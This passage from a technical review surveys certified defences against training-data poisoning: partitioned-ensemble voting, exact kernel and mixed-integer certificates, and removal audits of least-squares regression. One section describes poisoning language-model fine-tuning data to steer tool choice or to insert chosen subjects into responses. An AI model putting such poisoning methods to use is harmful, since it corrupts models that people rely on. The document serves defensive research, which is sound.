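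The best median radius on CIFAR-10 was thus about 44 times as large for label flips as for insertions and deletions, the reverse of the ranking in gradient training. The difference comes from the accuracy of the models, not from flips being less harmful to a given model, since one change can change only one vote in both columns. The label variant can use more accurate models because it assumes that all the images are genuine. Deleting an image could affect every vote, because it could alter the features that all the models share and would move later images in the sorted list to different parts. If the features came from a separate, trusted collection of images and the hash ignored labels, one deletion would affect only one part, and the ensemble would have the same radius for deletions as for flips.

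Levine and Feizi tested an extreme case of the variant on distinguishing ones from sevens. They divided the images into two clusters by similarity and gave each of 13,007 models a single label. Each model used its label to decide which cluster contained the ones and which the sevens. The ensemble was 95.5% accurate, and every correct prediction was certified against 5,952 label flips, or 45.8% of the training labels. The radius is this large because the unlabelled images already separate the two digits almost perfectly, so the labels are needed only to identify the clusters.

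### Later improvements and a possible limit

These figures date from 2020, and later work has increased the radii. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) splits the data into smaller parts and gives each part to several models. If each example reaches 32 of 1,600 models, one edit can affect at most 1/50 of the vote, the same as with 50 separate parts. But some of those 32 models may already vote for the runner-up, and the attacker gains nothing by changing them.

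If 20 of the 32 affected models vote for the leader, eight for the runner-up and four for other classes, the edit can narrow the gap by at most 2 × 20 + 4 = 44 votes, compared with the 64 assumed by the original method. On CIFAR-10, this approach raised the share of test images certified as correct against ten edits from 46.4% to 50.3%. The largest gains were 3.05 percentage points on MNIST, 3.87 on CIFAR-10 and 4.77 on a traffic-sign dataset. The approach required training up to 32 times as many models.

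Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* that no defence can tolerate more than roughly N/m edits to a training set of N examples, where m is the number of clean examples the best learning algorithm needs to predict an input accurately. With N/m edits, about one example in m is bad, so a random group of m will probably contain at least one. They prove this limit for several simplified problems, including one in which each class forms a round cloud of points.

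If the conjecture is true in general, a partitioned ensemble whose models learn from as few examples as possible comes within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Wang and colleagues tested this idea in practice by training the models on more varied, automatically modified copies of their images. At similar accuracy, the ensemble tolerated roughly twice as many edits on CIFAR-10 and more than three times as many on traffic signs. The conjecture counts insertions and removals together, so it does not predict which is more harmful.

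### Twenty hours or a few seconds

Sosnin and colleagues compared interval training with a partitioned ensemble on MNIST with flipped labels. Interval bounds are loose with ten classes, so they first compressed each image to 32 numbers. The compression did not weaken the guarantee, because the attacker could change only labels.

The ensemble of 3,000 models certified more predictions as correct than interval training at every budget tested. Sosnin and colleagues put its training time at about 20 hours, or 0.4 minutes per model, compared with a few seconds for interval training. However, their curve for the ensemble comes from the semi-supervised variant, for which Levine and Feizi report 0.16 minutes per model at this size, or eight hours in total, plus the time needed to learn the shared features. Many of the models can train in parallel, but the ensemble still requires thousands of times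 more computation than interval training.

Interval training certifies a single model, which a company can deploy as usual. To use the ensemble's certificates, the company would have to store all 3,000 models and run them for every prediction.

Using smaller models can remove the extra training time. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) reports experiments on 1.28 million small photographs in 1,000 classes. Computation in the networks grows roughly with the square of a layer's width, so Wang and Feizi divided each width by the square root of the number of models. Training 16 narrow models took 2.9 hours in total, compared with 5.3 hours for one wide model trained on all the data. Prediction was still slower, taking 119 seconds instead of 15 to classify 50,000 photographs in batches of 128. An ensemble of 16 models can certify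 a radius of at most eight.

### Looking inside the models

The ordinary certificate assumes that one flipped label can change a model's vote to any class. EnsembleCert, the method in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead uses the number of flips needed to change each model's vote.

Suppose five models vote four to one for "cat" over "dog". Changing two votes reverses the result, so the ordinary certificate covers only one flip. If the four "cat" models would need three, five, eight and nine flips to switch to "dog", the smallest successful attack takes 3 + 5 = 8 flips. The certified radius is therefore seven.

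With more classes, an attacker might also move a vote from "cat" to a third class, which narrows the gap by one instead of two but may take fewer flips. For each rival class, EnsembleCert finds the combination that needs the fewest flips by solving a knapsack problem, a standard optimisation problem in which each option has a weight (here, the flips it takes) and a value (here, how much it narrows the gap). The solving time grows with the square of the number of models. Finding when each rival would overtake the original winner is enough, because if some other class ended up in first place, the prediction would have changed anyway.

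On CIFAR-10 with only ten parts, EnsembleCert certified a median of 219 label flips, while the ordinary certificate could not exceed five. The ordinary certificate assumes that one flip always changes a model's vote, which reduced the certified radius by at least 97%. With 1,000 parts, the median was 173 and EnsembleCert had no advantage over the ordinary certificate. Each model had only about 50 labels, and one flip was often enough to change its vote. On MNIST, the median fell from 356 with 12 parts to 82 with 1,200.

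The ensembles with few parts did best when training strongly discouraged large weights, which limits the influence of individual labels. With weaker limits, using more parts initially increased the radius. The flip counts come from a method that treats each network as infinitely wide, so they are only approximate for real networks. (The next section explains that method.)

For networks of ordinary width, the researchers used the interval method of Sosnin and colleagues to find a number of flips that each model was guaranteed to withstand. The ensemble's certificates again improved substantially when the number of parts was small or moderate. Interval training and voting can therefore be used together, with intervals certifying each model and the vote combining the results.

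The experiments cover only label flips, but the same calculation would work for deletions, given a lower bound on the number of deletions needed to change each model's vote. Interval bounds are often tighter for deletions than for flips, so this calculation could restore the advantage deletion loses when the certificate treats every altered part alike.

### Certificates for generated text

A classifier gives one answer, but a language model generates a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token depends on those before it, so altering an early token can change the rest of the text. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends partitioned ensembles to this setting. The attacker can make up to a fixed number of insertions and deletions in the fine-tuning data, and a replacement counts as two edits. Each edit affects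 one shard, the paper's term for a separate part of the data.

They define two guarantees for a given prompt and budget:

- **Stability** means that no permitted change to the data can alter any of the first L tokens of the response.
- **Validity** means that no permitted change can make the model produce a specified harmful token or phrase.

Suppose a user asks how to clean a kitchen counter. If altered training data changed the first word of the response from "You" to "To", the response would be unstable, but the change might be harmless. Validity instead depends on whether altered data could make the model recommend something harmful, such as mixing bleach with ammonia.

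Preventing a particular response can be much easier than preventing any change. Suppose 20 models vote on the next token, with ten votes for A, nine for B and one for a harmful token C. One edit can change the result by moving a vote from A to B. For C to win outright, the attacker needs seven edits, moving four votes from A and three from B. C then has eight votes, and A and B have six each. Six edits can produce only a tie. Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, calculates the minimum number of edits needed to make a chosen token win, for any number of candidate tokens.

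To certify a longer response, the models vote on one token at a time. The certified radius of the whole response is the smallest radius at any position. The models can instead generate whole phrases separately and vote once on each phrase. This is faster, but slight differences in wording split the vote and weaken the guarantee.

Ghitu and Wicker tested validity on a language model that chooses software tools to carry out requests. They divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards and fine-tuned a separate copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each. They counted every valid tool call other than the ensemble's choice as harmful. The median radius was 249 edits, or 0.5% of the training examples, just below the maximum of 250. Because a replacement counts as two edits, the same radius covers 124 replacements.

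Such a high median means that the copies agreed almost unanimously on at least half the requests. They could still agree on the wrong tool, and the ensemble chose the correct one 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. All 500 copies started from the same pretrained model, so the certificate does not cover tampering with the pretraining data.

Running the copies one after another on one GPU took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running them in parallel could remove most of the delay but would require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made the ensemble about six times faster, but reduced its accuracy to 54% and its median radius to 163.

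Free-form text was harder to keep stable. In a separate test, Ghitu and Wicker fine-tuned 20 copies of another one-billion-parameter model on human preference data. The ordinary vote certified an average of 6.1 tokens as stable when allowing for one edit, and half a token when allowing for nine. The corresponding averages for validity were 20.8 and 9.2 tokens, assuming the model had already begun the unsafe response.

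The researchers also tried a real attack that altered 10% of the preference data to insert a chosen subject, such as Tesla or immigration, into the model's responses. The attack succeeded 48.9% and 40.5% of the time against two single models, but only 5.7% and 2.9% of the time against the corresponding ensembles of 20. Across all 24 combinations of model, subject and sampling setting, success rates ranged from 1.3% to 48.9% for single models and never exceeded 6% for ensembles.

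No certificate covers an attack of this size, because 20 models can certify at most ten edits. The ensemble's resistance is an experimental result, and an attacker who chose which shards to alter might succeed more often.

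## Exact certificates for label and feature changes

The flip counts that EnsembleCert combines come from an exact method that treats each network as infinitely wide. If an exact certificate fails to cover a prediction, some permitted dataset changes that prediction. Exact methods could therefore show whether removal does less harm than other changes or is only easier to bound. Researchers have made certificates exact either by idealising the network so that its training has a simple solution, or by keeping ordinary gradient descent and passing every training step to an optimisation solver.

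### Infinitely wide networks

A gradient step on one training example also changes a network's output on other inputs. The *neural tangent kernel* Q(x, x′) measures how much a small step on x′ changes the output at x. Q changes during training in a finite-width network, but in an infinitely wide one it stays fixed and depends only on the two inputs and the architecture.

If such a network trains with the loss of a support vector machine, it makes the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses Q to measure similarity. For a new input t, both compute

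score(t) = sum of αᵢ × yᵢ × Q(t, xᵢ) over all training examples

where each label yᵢ is 1 or −1 and the sign of the score gives the class. Training chooses a weight αᵢ for each example, between 0 and a fixed limit C. An example gets zero weight if yᵢ × score(xᵢ) is above 1 and the full weight C if it is below 1. Only an example exactly at 1 can have a weight in between.

Feature perturbations are harder for this approach to handle than label flips, because Q depends on the examples' features but not on their labels.

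### Flipped labels

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, used this equivalence to build LabelCert, the first exact certificate for neural networks against poisoned training data. The problem is nested: the attacker chooses labels, and training then chooses the best weights for those labels. LabelCert turns it into a single optimisation problem:

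1. It replaces training with the rule for the weights αᵢ. The training problem is convex, so any weights that obey the rule are optimal.
2. It gives each example three yes-or-no variables, one for its label and two for which part of the rule applies.
3. It replaces each product of a label and a weight with linear inequalities. A label can only be 1 or −1, so four inequalities are enough to force the product to equal αᵢ or −αᵢ.

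A solver then looks for the labels that push the score furthest against the original prediction. If the score still keeps its sign, the prediction is certified stable. All three steps are exact, so the method is sound and complete, but the solving time can grow exponentially with the number of labels.

Sabanayagam and colleagues tested LabelCert on graph neural networks, which classify linked items, such as research papers that cite each other. These tasks often have few labels, and one citation network had 20 labelled papers, ten in each of two classes. Against one flipped label, LabelCert certified 79.1% of predictions as correct for the most robust graph network, but 22.7% for an ordinary neural network that ignored the citations. Against four flips, it certified no predictions for any of the graph networks. Because the method is exact, each prediction has some set of four flips that would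 reverse it.

When the attacker had to use the same four label flips against all 50 papers in a sample, more than 40% of the predictions were certain to stay the same in each graph network shown. This share barely fell as the budget rose from three flips to six, and Sabanayagam and colleagues could not explain the plateau.

Brute force could check these results, although the LabelCert paper describes exhaustive search as infeasible beyond one or two flips. There are only 4,845 ways to flip four of 20 labels, and a support vector machine trains on 20 examples in a fraction of a second. With 200 labels, there would be about 65 million ways to flip four. LabelCert is practical for up to a few hundred labels.

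### Equal weights and an exact comparison

ScaLabelCert, the method in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, avoids the exponential computation by making C very small. If C times the sum of |Q(xᵢ, xⱼ)| over all j is at most 1 for every example i, no example's score can exceed 1, so every weight αᵢ equals C regardless of the labels.

The prediction becomes a vote in which each training example is weighted by its similarity to the new input. Let aᵢ be the support that example i gives to the current prediction, negative if it votes the other way, and let S be the total. Flipping example i's label changes its vote from aᵢ to −aᵢ, so S falls by 2aᵢ. The best attack flips labels in decreasing order of aᵢ until S becomes negative.

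The paper considers only label flips, but the same formula covers the other kinds of change, provided C is small enough to keep the weights equal for every permitted dataset. Deleting an example takes away aᵢ. Adding an example takes away at most B, the largest opposing vote possible from any permitted example. If Q is a plain dot product, moving an example's features by up to ε takes away at most ε times the sum of the absolute values of the new input's features.

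Suppose seven training examples give support of 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, −1 and −1, so S is 13. Let B be 9, and suppose a feature change can take away at most 0.5.

| Kind of change | Largest loss of support from one change | Exact radius in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature perturbation | 0.5 | 7 (all the examples) |
| Removal | aᵢ | 3 |
| Insertion | B | 1 |
| Label flip | 2aᵢ | 1 |
| Substitution | aᵢ + B | 0 |

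Here the advantage of removal over label flips is real, and for any set of votes the radius for removal is at least twice the radius for flips. If no r flips can reverse the prediction, the r largest supports add up to at most S/2. The next r are no larger, so the top 2r add up to at most S, and deleting them cannot make the total negative. The radius for feature perturbation again has no fixed rank among the three. If each feature change could take away 4.4 instead of 0.5, three changes would reverse the prediction, so the radius for feature perturbation would be two, below the radius for removal.

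The comparison depends on equal weights, so the model cannot rely more on informative examples. Small values of C favour robustness over accuracy, although the researchers found accuracy remained competitive. On CIFAR-10, ScaLabelCert certified some predictions of a single model as correct against 1,000 label flips, 2% of the total. The ordinary certificate for an ensemble of 1,000 models cannot cover more than 500 flips. As with Levine and Feizi's label variant, the guarantee assumes the images are genuine.

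With a larger C, deleting one example can change the weights of the others, so the simple sums no longer apply. Deleting an example from a support vector machine is the same as forcing its weight to zero, so LabelCert could be extended to this case with one yes-or-no variable per example for whether it is deleted. The labels would be known, so the products in the third step would disappear and the program would be simpler than the one for label flips. Sabanayagam and colleagues did not test removal.

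### Feature changes alter the kernel

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2024) presents QPCert, a method for feature perturbation that starts from the same support vector machine. QPCert computes a lower and an upper limit for every entry of Q over all permitted feature changes. The optimisation problem contains products of a weight αⱼ and an entry Qᵢⱼ. Both can now vary continuously, so the four inequalities used for labels no longer work. QPCert instead allows each product to take any value between αⱼ times the entry's lower limit and αⱼ times its upper limit.

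This loses nothing for a single product. The slack arises because QPCert treats the entries of Q as independent. Suppose each input has a single feature and each entry of Q is the product of two inputs. An attacker can move one training input from 1 to anywhere between 0.9 and 1.1, while a second training input and the test input both stay at 1. The altered input then has the same similarity to both. QPCert also allows a similarity of 0.9 to one and 1.1 to the other, which no dataset produces, so the method is sound but incomplete.

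Gosch and colleagues prove that, when the network's activations are linear, each limit on Q is attained by some permitted change. Even then, one dataset may not attain all the limits at once. The 128-point half-moons experiment also used a separate interval for each parameter, so one dataset may not attain all of those limits at once either.

QPCert lets the attacker change every example in a fixed untrusted set, whereas LabelCert lets the attacker flip the labels of any n examples. If an analyst suspects that 5% of the data has been altered but cannot say which 5%, every unverified example must go into QPCert's untrusted set. Gosch and colleagues acknowledge that this can make the guarantees overly pessimistic.

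They tested QPCert on citation and Wikipedia graphs with 20 labelled items each, again ten per class. It certified some predictions as correct even when the attacker could slightly change the features of all 20. No certificate would be possible if the attacker could replace all 20 arbitrarily. Graph networks did better than an ordinary network that did not use the links, but they were also exposed to changes in unlabelled items, whose features they use during training.

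To estimate the slack, Gosch and colleagues ran an attack that calculates how each feature change would affect the trained model. For small changes, the share of predictions that the attack failed to change was close to the certified share, but the gap widened as the permitted changes grew. They attribute the gap to the separate limits on Q, although a stronger attack might also have narrowed it. They warn that some differences between networks may be due to how tight the limits are, since the network with linear activations had both the tightest limits and some of the best results.

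### The price of infinite width

Real networks have finite width, so their outputs differ from those of the support vector machine. For a network whose narrowest layer has w units, the difference is at most (ln w)/√w times a constant that depends on the network, with a probability that approaches 1 as w grows. The factor (ln w)/√w falls slowly, from 0.46 at a width of 100 to 0.09 at 10,000.

For a real, finite network, the certificate is therefore neither exact nor certain. If the score is 0.01 under the worst permitted labels, LabelCert certifies the prediction, but a finite network whose output differs from that score by 0.02 could still give the other answer. A sound certificate would need the worst score to exceed a bound on this difference, and that bound holds only with high probability.

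The idealised network also cannot learn new features, because its measure of similarity never changes. However, unlike the certificates of Abstract Gradient Training, its certificates do not depend on the order of the data or on a particular set of starting parameters.

### Training steps as constraints

The second approach keeps the finite network and its actual training run. Sosnin and colleagues describe how to write the altered data, every forward and backward pass, and every parameter update as constraints in one mixed-integer program, a problem with both yes-or-no and continuous variables. The solver then searches for the most damaging permitted dataset.

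In every version, a binary variable sᵢ equals 1 if the attacker alters or removes example i, and the sᵢ sum to at most n. Each sᵢ keeps the same value at every step, so the attacker cannot pick different examples in each batch, which interval bounds would allow. In the table, gᵢ is the gradient of example i, and b is the batch size.

| Kind of change | Constraint |
|---|---|
| Feature perturbation | xᵢ − εsᵢ ≤ x̃ᵢ ≤ xᵢ + εsᵢ |
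| Label flip (labels 0 and 1) | yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) ≤ ỹᵢ ≤ yᵢ(1 − sᵢ) + sᵢ |
| Removal | average gradient = (sum of (1 − sᵢ)gᵢ) / (b − sum of sᵢ) |
| Substitution | average gradient = (sum of (1 − sᵢ)gᵢ + sum of the new examples' gradients) / b |

If sᵢ is 0, the first two constraints force the example to keep its original features and label. If sᵢ is 1, the features can move by up to ε and the label can take either value.

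Removal is the simplest case for interval bounds, but it is harder to express in the exact program. The divisor depends on how many removed examples fall in each batch, which makes the constraint nonlinear. Multiplying both sides by the divisor replaces the fraction with products of binary and continuous variables. If the continuous variables have known bounds, linear inequalities can represent these products exactly, as in LabelCert.

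Removal also simplifies other parts of the program, because the remaining examples keep their known features and labels. In a linear model, the score w·x is then linear in the unknown weights, whereas changeable features would make it a product of unknown weights and unknown features. Removal may therefore take no longer to solve, despite the awkward divisor, but Sosnin and colleagues report no running times for it.

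Substitution adds the most variables. Each new example needs variables for its features and label, and for a forward and a backward pass at every training step, because the original it will replace is not fixed in advance. The new examples must also come from a bounded region.

### Results from 2026

Sosnin and colleagues (2026) solved mixed-integer programs for exact certification of linear models on three small datasets. Each run had eight processor threads and a one-hour limit.

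| Dataset | Training and test examples | What the attacker can change | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris (two species of flower) | 80 and 20 | 8 examples, by substitution | Better encodings and a search for attacks greatly reduced the time needed to prove the worst case |
| Diabetes (disease progression) | 320 and 89 | 50 numeric labels, by up to 0.5 each | The worst attack made the training loss oscillate instead of settling |
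| Half-moons | 100 and 40 | Labels, by flipping | The solver proved the worst case for up to five flips |

The solver could handle 50 altered labels in the diabetes data but only five in the half-moons data. One likely reason is that the support vector machine's loss needs a yes-or-no variable for every example at every step, to record whether the example is inside the margin, while the squared error used for numeric labels needs none.

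The Iris experiment had 16 training steps, so eight new examples required up to 128 extra forward and backward passes, on top of 320 for the original data. A more compact encoding needs no extra passes and lets each of the 80 original examples move anywhere in the permitted region. However, the solver must then start from loose limits on every example, including the 72 that stay unchanged. Using separate variables for the new examples gave tighter limits.

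Tighter limits helped the solver prove that no worse attack existed but did little to help it find strong attacks. The researchers therefore added a local search, which swaps a few altered examples for unaltered ones, retrains many models in parallel and passes any stronger attack it finds to the solver.

The exact program starts from the bounds that interval methods compute, so its guarantees are never weaker than theirs, even if the solver times out. Its objective counts errors across the whole test set, so the guarantee is collective.

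None of these exact studies compares removal with label or feature changes on the same model. The 2026 paper does not model removal, and its experiments do not test small feature changes, although its encoding covers them. *Abstract Gradient Training* encodes removal, but its exact results for a full training run cover only a label flip. LabelCert and QPCert both use a citation network with 20 labelled papers, but they give the attacker different choices, and QPCert's bounds are not tight.

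## Linear regression, where removal is the harder case

Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a linear model, has an exact certificate for label changes that takes little more than sorting a list to compute. Removal, which was the easier case in gradient training, is much harder to certify here because deleting an example changes a matrix that the method has to invert.

### An exact formula for labels

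Least squares chooses the weights θ that minimise the sum of squared differences between predictions and labels. If the matrix X has one row of features for each training example, and y lists the labels, the solution is

θ = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

The prediction for a new input x is therefore a weighted sum of the training labels:

prediction = z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ + … , where z = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ

The weights z depend on the features but not on the labels. Moving label i by up to ν moves the prediction by up to ν|zᵢ|, and the effects of several moves add up, so the worst change from n labels is exactly ν times the sum of the n largest |zᵢ|.

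*Certifying Data-Bias Robustness in Linear Regression* (Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni, 2022) uses this formula to build a sound and complete certificate. Each label can have its own range, so an analyst can assume, for example, that only women's salaries are too low. For two classes, the method treats the labels as numbers and compares the prediction with a cut-off. The best attack flips the labels whose change moves the prediction furthest towards the cut-off.

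The table shows the percentage of test predictions that were stable.

| Labels flipped | Handwritten ones and sevens | High or low income | COMPAS (reoffending) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 98.3 | 91.1 | 96.2 |
| 1% | 84.4 | 50.7 | 72.8 |
| 3% | 38.8 | 12.1 | 31.9 |

When 1% of the income labels may be wrong, 49.3% of the predictions can be reversed by some choice of flips, and none of this instability comes from looseness in the bound. In a later experiment on mortgage applications, Meyer and colleagues found that flipping 1% of the labels could reverse 38.7% of the predictions.

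They also tried a faster method, which computes an interval for each weight in θ once and reuses the intervals for every input. Checking 10,000 inputs took 22 seconds instead of 443. But in one comparison with 2% of labels wrong, 80% of predictions were stable and the faster method certified none of them. Each interval was as narrow as possible, so all the imprecision came from treating the weights as independent.

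### One influential point

Fitting a line through the origin to nine points at (1, 0) and one at (10, 10) gives a slope of 100/109 = 0.917, which is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x². Raising the last label from 10 to 11 increases the slope by 10/109 = 0.092. Deleting that point leaves only the nine points at (1, 0), so the slope falls to zero, a change ten times as large as the one from relabelling.

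Konrad and Kuschnig (2026), in *Finding Most Influential Sets*, give an exact formula for the fall in the slope when any group of points is removed:

fall in slope = (sum of xᵢrᵢ over the removed points) / (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining points)

Here rᵢ is the point's residual, its label minus its prediction. The last point has a residual of 10 − 9.17 = 0.83, so the numerator is 8.26. Removing the point shrinks the denominator from 109 to 9, which gives 8.26/9 = 0.917.

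The line passes close to the last point only because that point has pulled the line towards itself. Removing a well-fitted example has little effect on a single gradient step of logistic regression, but in least squares the example may be well fitted only because it is in the training data.

*Leverage* measures this pull. With one feature, a point's leverage is its x² divided by the sum of x² over all points. The last point has a leverage of 100/109 = 0.917, and each of the others has 0.009. If the last point's label rises by 1, the line's prediction for it rises by 0.917. A line fitted without the point misses it by its residual from the full fit divided by one minus its leverage, which is 0.826/0.083 = 10.

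With several features, a few examples can have high leverage in one direction even if none of their feature values looks extreme on its own. Suppose floor area and number of rooms rise together across almost all the houses in a dataset. The few houses that break the pattern determine how the model divides the price between the two features. Without them, many different divisions fit almost equally well, and the prediction for a new house that also breaks the pattern could change a great deal.

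Deleting a point has the same effect as changing its label to the value predicted by a model fitted without it, because a point that the model fits perfectly adds no error. In the example, deleting the last point is equivalent to changing its label from 10 to 0. Deleting any group of points is likewise equivalent to changing their labels, so removals can never do more harm than label changes of unlimited size. In the example, deletion is worse than a label change only if ν is below 10.

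Deleting an example has the same effect as changing its label to the value predicted by a model fitted without it. Flipping a label coded as −1 or 1 moves it by 2, so deletion changes a prediction more than a flip only if that predicted value differs from the label by more than 2. This equivalence does not make removal easy to certify, because the label changes depend on the model fitted after the removal.

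### Audits of published studies

Economists often care about the sign of one weight, such as the effect of a loan programme on household profits. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* introduced a fast search for a small group of observations whose removal would flip the sign. The method calculates how much the estimate would change if each observation counted for slightly less, selects the observations with the largest effects, and repeats the analysis without them.

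In a study of microcredit in Mexico, removing a single household out of about 16,500 changed the sign of the effect on profits. In a study of Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, removing less than 1% of the sample produced a statistically significant result of the opposite sign for most of the health outcomes. Other results in the same audit withstood the removal of 5% or even 10%. *Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2024) reports that removing less than 0.5% of the data is often enough to overturn influential findings.

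These searches rank observations by their individual effects, which can be misleading. For the ten-point example, the ranking method estimates that deleting the last point would lower the slope by 8.26/109 = 0.076, one-twelfth of the true change. With two points at (10, 10) instead of one, the slope is 0.957. Deleting both lowers it to zero, but deleting either one lowers it by only 0.04 because the other keeps the slope high, an effect statisticians call *masking*.

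In *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, Freund and Hopkins (2023) found published papers in which the result of such a search was mistaken for a certificate, even though the search can miss a smaller damaging group. One, on incarceration in the American South, reported that overturning its result would require removing at least 19% of the data, but Freund and Hopkins found that removing less than 6% was enough. Another, on whether autocracies exaggerate their economic growth, reported at least 5%, but removing about 3% was enough.

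### How hard is the worst case?

For a single slope, Konrad and Kuschnig can find the most damaging group of any size exactly. Their algorithm starts with a guess for the largest possible change, called η, and repeats three steps:

1. Give each point the score xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², which rewards both a large residual effect and a large reduction in the denominator.
2. Select the n points with the highest scores.
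3. Replace η with the change that removing those points would cause.

When the selected group stops changing, removing any other group of that size cannot shift the estimate further. Finding the worst 100,000 removals from a million points took less than 0.2 seconds, and the algorithm never needed more than six rounds in the main speed tests. In two of seven microcredit trials, removing one observation reversed the sign of the effect, and removing 15 was enough in all seven.

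The method can control for other variables by first subtracting the part of each quantity that they predict. But it does not repeat this adjustment after removing points, so the answer is exact only for the adjusted data.

The problem becomes harder when a removal can change several weights at once. In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) gave an exact algorithm for a version in which observations can be partly removed. Its running time grows as a power of the number of observations, with an exponent proportional to the cube of the number of features. They also proved that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to the number of features, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long certain logic problems take to solve. The label formula avoids this difficulty because it only needs the N weights in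 z, however many features there are.

Freund and Hopkins instead give the problem to a commercial optimisation solver. Each observation has a yes-or-no variable for whether it stays, and the constraints require the model's weights to be the least-squares solution for the observations that remain. Unlike the mixed-integer programs for gradient training, this one needs no variables for individual training steps. It is difficult because the yes-or-no variables are multiplied by the unknown weights.

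The solver brought its upper and lower limits to within 1% of each other on 94% of the two-feature regressions tried with the Boston Housing data, compared with 8% for Moitra and Rohatgi's algorithms. With more features, the solver still found damaging groups of examples but often could not rule out smaller ones. In a synthetic dataset with 1,000 examples and four features, it could not prove that removing even one example was safe. A method based on the eigenvalues of the data showed that reversing the sign would require removing at least 10% of the examples, but it gave no improvement on real datasets.

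### ACRE

Rubinstein and Hopkins's algorithm, ACRE, produces certificates for much larger problems by giving up on finding the exact worst case. It first rescales the features so that XᵀX is the identity matrix. It then divides the effect of removing a group into two parts:

- The main part is the effect that the removal would have if the matrix stayed the same. This is a sum with one term for each removed example, so sorting the terms gives its largest possible value, A.
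- The correction accounts for the change in the matrix. ACRE does not calculate it exactly but proves that it is at most P × Q / (1 − H).

H bounds how much of the data's spread the removal can take away in any direction, Q bounds the change in the matrix along the direction of interest, and P bounds the combined effect of the removed residuals. ACRE computes all three bounds by sorting products between pairs of examples. The change is then at most A + PQ/(1 − H).

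For one removal from the ten-point example, H is the leverage of the last point, 0.917. A is 0.076 and the limit on the correction is 0.841, and the two add up to exactly 0.917. As H approaches 1, the limit grows without bound, because the removal might leave some direction with no data. The direction of interest can be a single weight or the features of a new input, so the same calculation can certify a prediction.

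ACRE can certify only a few removals when the data include a small category. The study of autocracies has a separate weight for each country and only eight observations for Montenegro. Removing all eight would leave Montenegro's weight undetermined, so ACRE could certify no more than seven removals, even though the study's conclusion does not depend on that weight. An extended version, OHARE, first subtracts each category's averages, then bounds how much removals could change those averages. It considers every way of dividing the removals among the categories.

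The table shows five of the 14 regressions that Rubinstein and Hopkins tested. If the last two columns agree, the exact number of removals needed to reverse the sign is known.

| Regression | Observations | Removals needed, at least | Smallest group found that reverses the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autocracy and reported growth | 3,895 | 29 | 110 |
| Mexican cash transfers, ineligible households, period 8 | 4,543 | 5 | 5 |
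| Mexican cash transfers, ineligible households, period 9 | 3,769 | 17 | 21 |
| Mexican cash transfers, eligible households, period 10 | 10,368 | 178 | 555 |
| Oregon Medicaid, general health | 23,361 | 77 | 257 |

The two numbers differed by a factor of at most 3.8 in all 14 regressions. Earlier methods gave no useful certificates for real datasets with four or more features. Each regression took less than ten minutes, though the largest needed over 50 gigabytes of memory to store the products of pairs of examples.

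Leverage also loosened the limits for the cash transfer data. About 50 of more than 10,000 households accounted for over 80% of the variation in land ownership, so removing them could take away most of the information about that feature. Rubinstein and Hopkins replaced land area with its logarithm, which let them certify many more removals. The new certificates apply only to the model with the logarithm.

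They leave small changes to the features as an open problem. Those changes also alter the matrix, so the simple formula for labels does not cover them.

### When least squares withstands removals

Azar, Feldman and Nadler (2025), in *Robustness of OLS to sample removals*, studied how sensitive linear regression is to removals when nothing is wrong with the data. They assumed independent examples, few extreme values, and features that vary enough in every direction. Under these conditions, the effect of even the worst removals shrinks to zero as the dataset grows, provided the share removed also shrinks to zero. If that share stays fixed, at 5% for example, the effect does not disappear.

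Even a small shift in the slope can overturn a finding. Suppose a dataset has 10,000 examples and one feature, and both the feature and the label noise have a standard deviation of 1. The theory implies that removing the worst 50 examples, or 0.5%, shifts the slope by at least about 0.023. The slope's standard error is 0.01, so an estimate of 0.02 would be statistically significant, yet removing those examples could change its sign. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* also found that weak effects in noisy data can be fragile even if the model is correct and the dataset is large.

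*Testing Most Influential Sets* (2025) derives the distribution of the largest influence that a group of data points would have by chance, so that analysts can test whether the influence they observe is excessive.

Azar and colleagues also used simulations to check how tight ACRE's upper bound is. With one feature and up to 5% of examples removed, the bound was at most 1.3 times their theoretical minimum. With 200 features, it became very loose once more than about 3% of examples were removed.

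They traced the fragility of the published studies to data that violate the studies' assumptions. Removing five households can reverse the result of the cash-transfer regression, and those households consumed an average of 2,018 pesos, compared with 219 for the whole sample. In the study of autocracies, the influential observations came from only a few countries and years, so they were not independent.

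Azar and colleagues refitted the cash-transfer models with the Huber loss, which limits the influence of large residuals. For ineligible households in period 9, the smallest damaging group they found grew from 21 to 124. For the regression that had needed five removals, the number stayed at five, but that effect was not statistically significant originally.

The Huber loss limits the effect of large residuals but not of leverage. In the ten-point example, the last point's residual is only 0.83. With the threshold of 1 that Azar and colleagues used, the Huber loss gives the same slope as least squares, and deleting the point still reduces the slope to zero.

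## Deletion requests and private predictions

Abstract Gradient Training gives its tightest bounds for removal and its loosest for substitution. Removal certificates suit a company handling deletion requests, though a loose bound leaves some queries without a certified answer. Substitution certificates help hide what any one person's record contains, since that record could have been anything. If the substitution bound is loose, it adds noise, which makes more answers wrong.

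### Answering queries while requests wait

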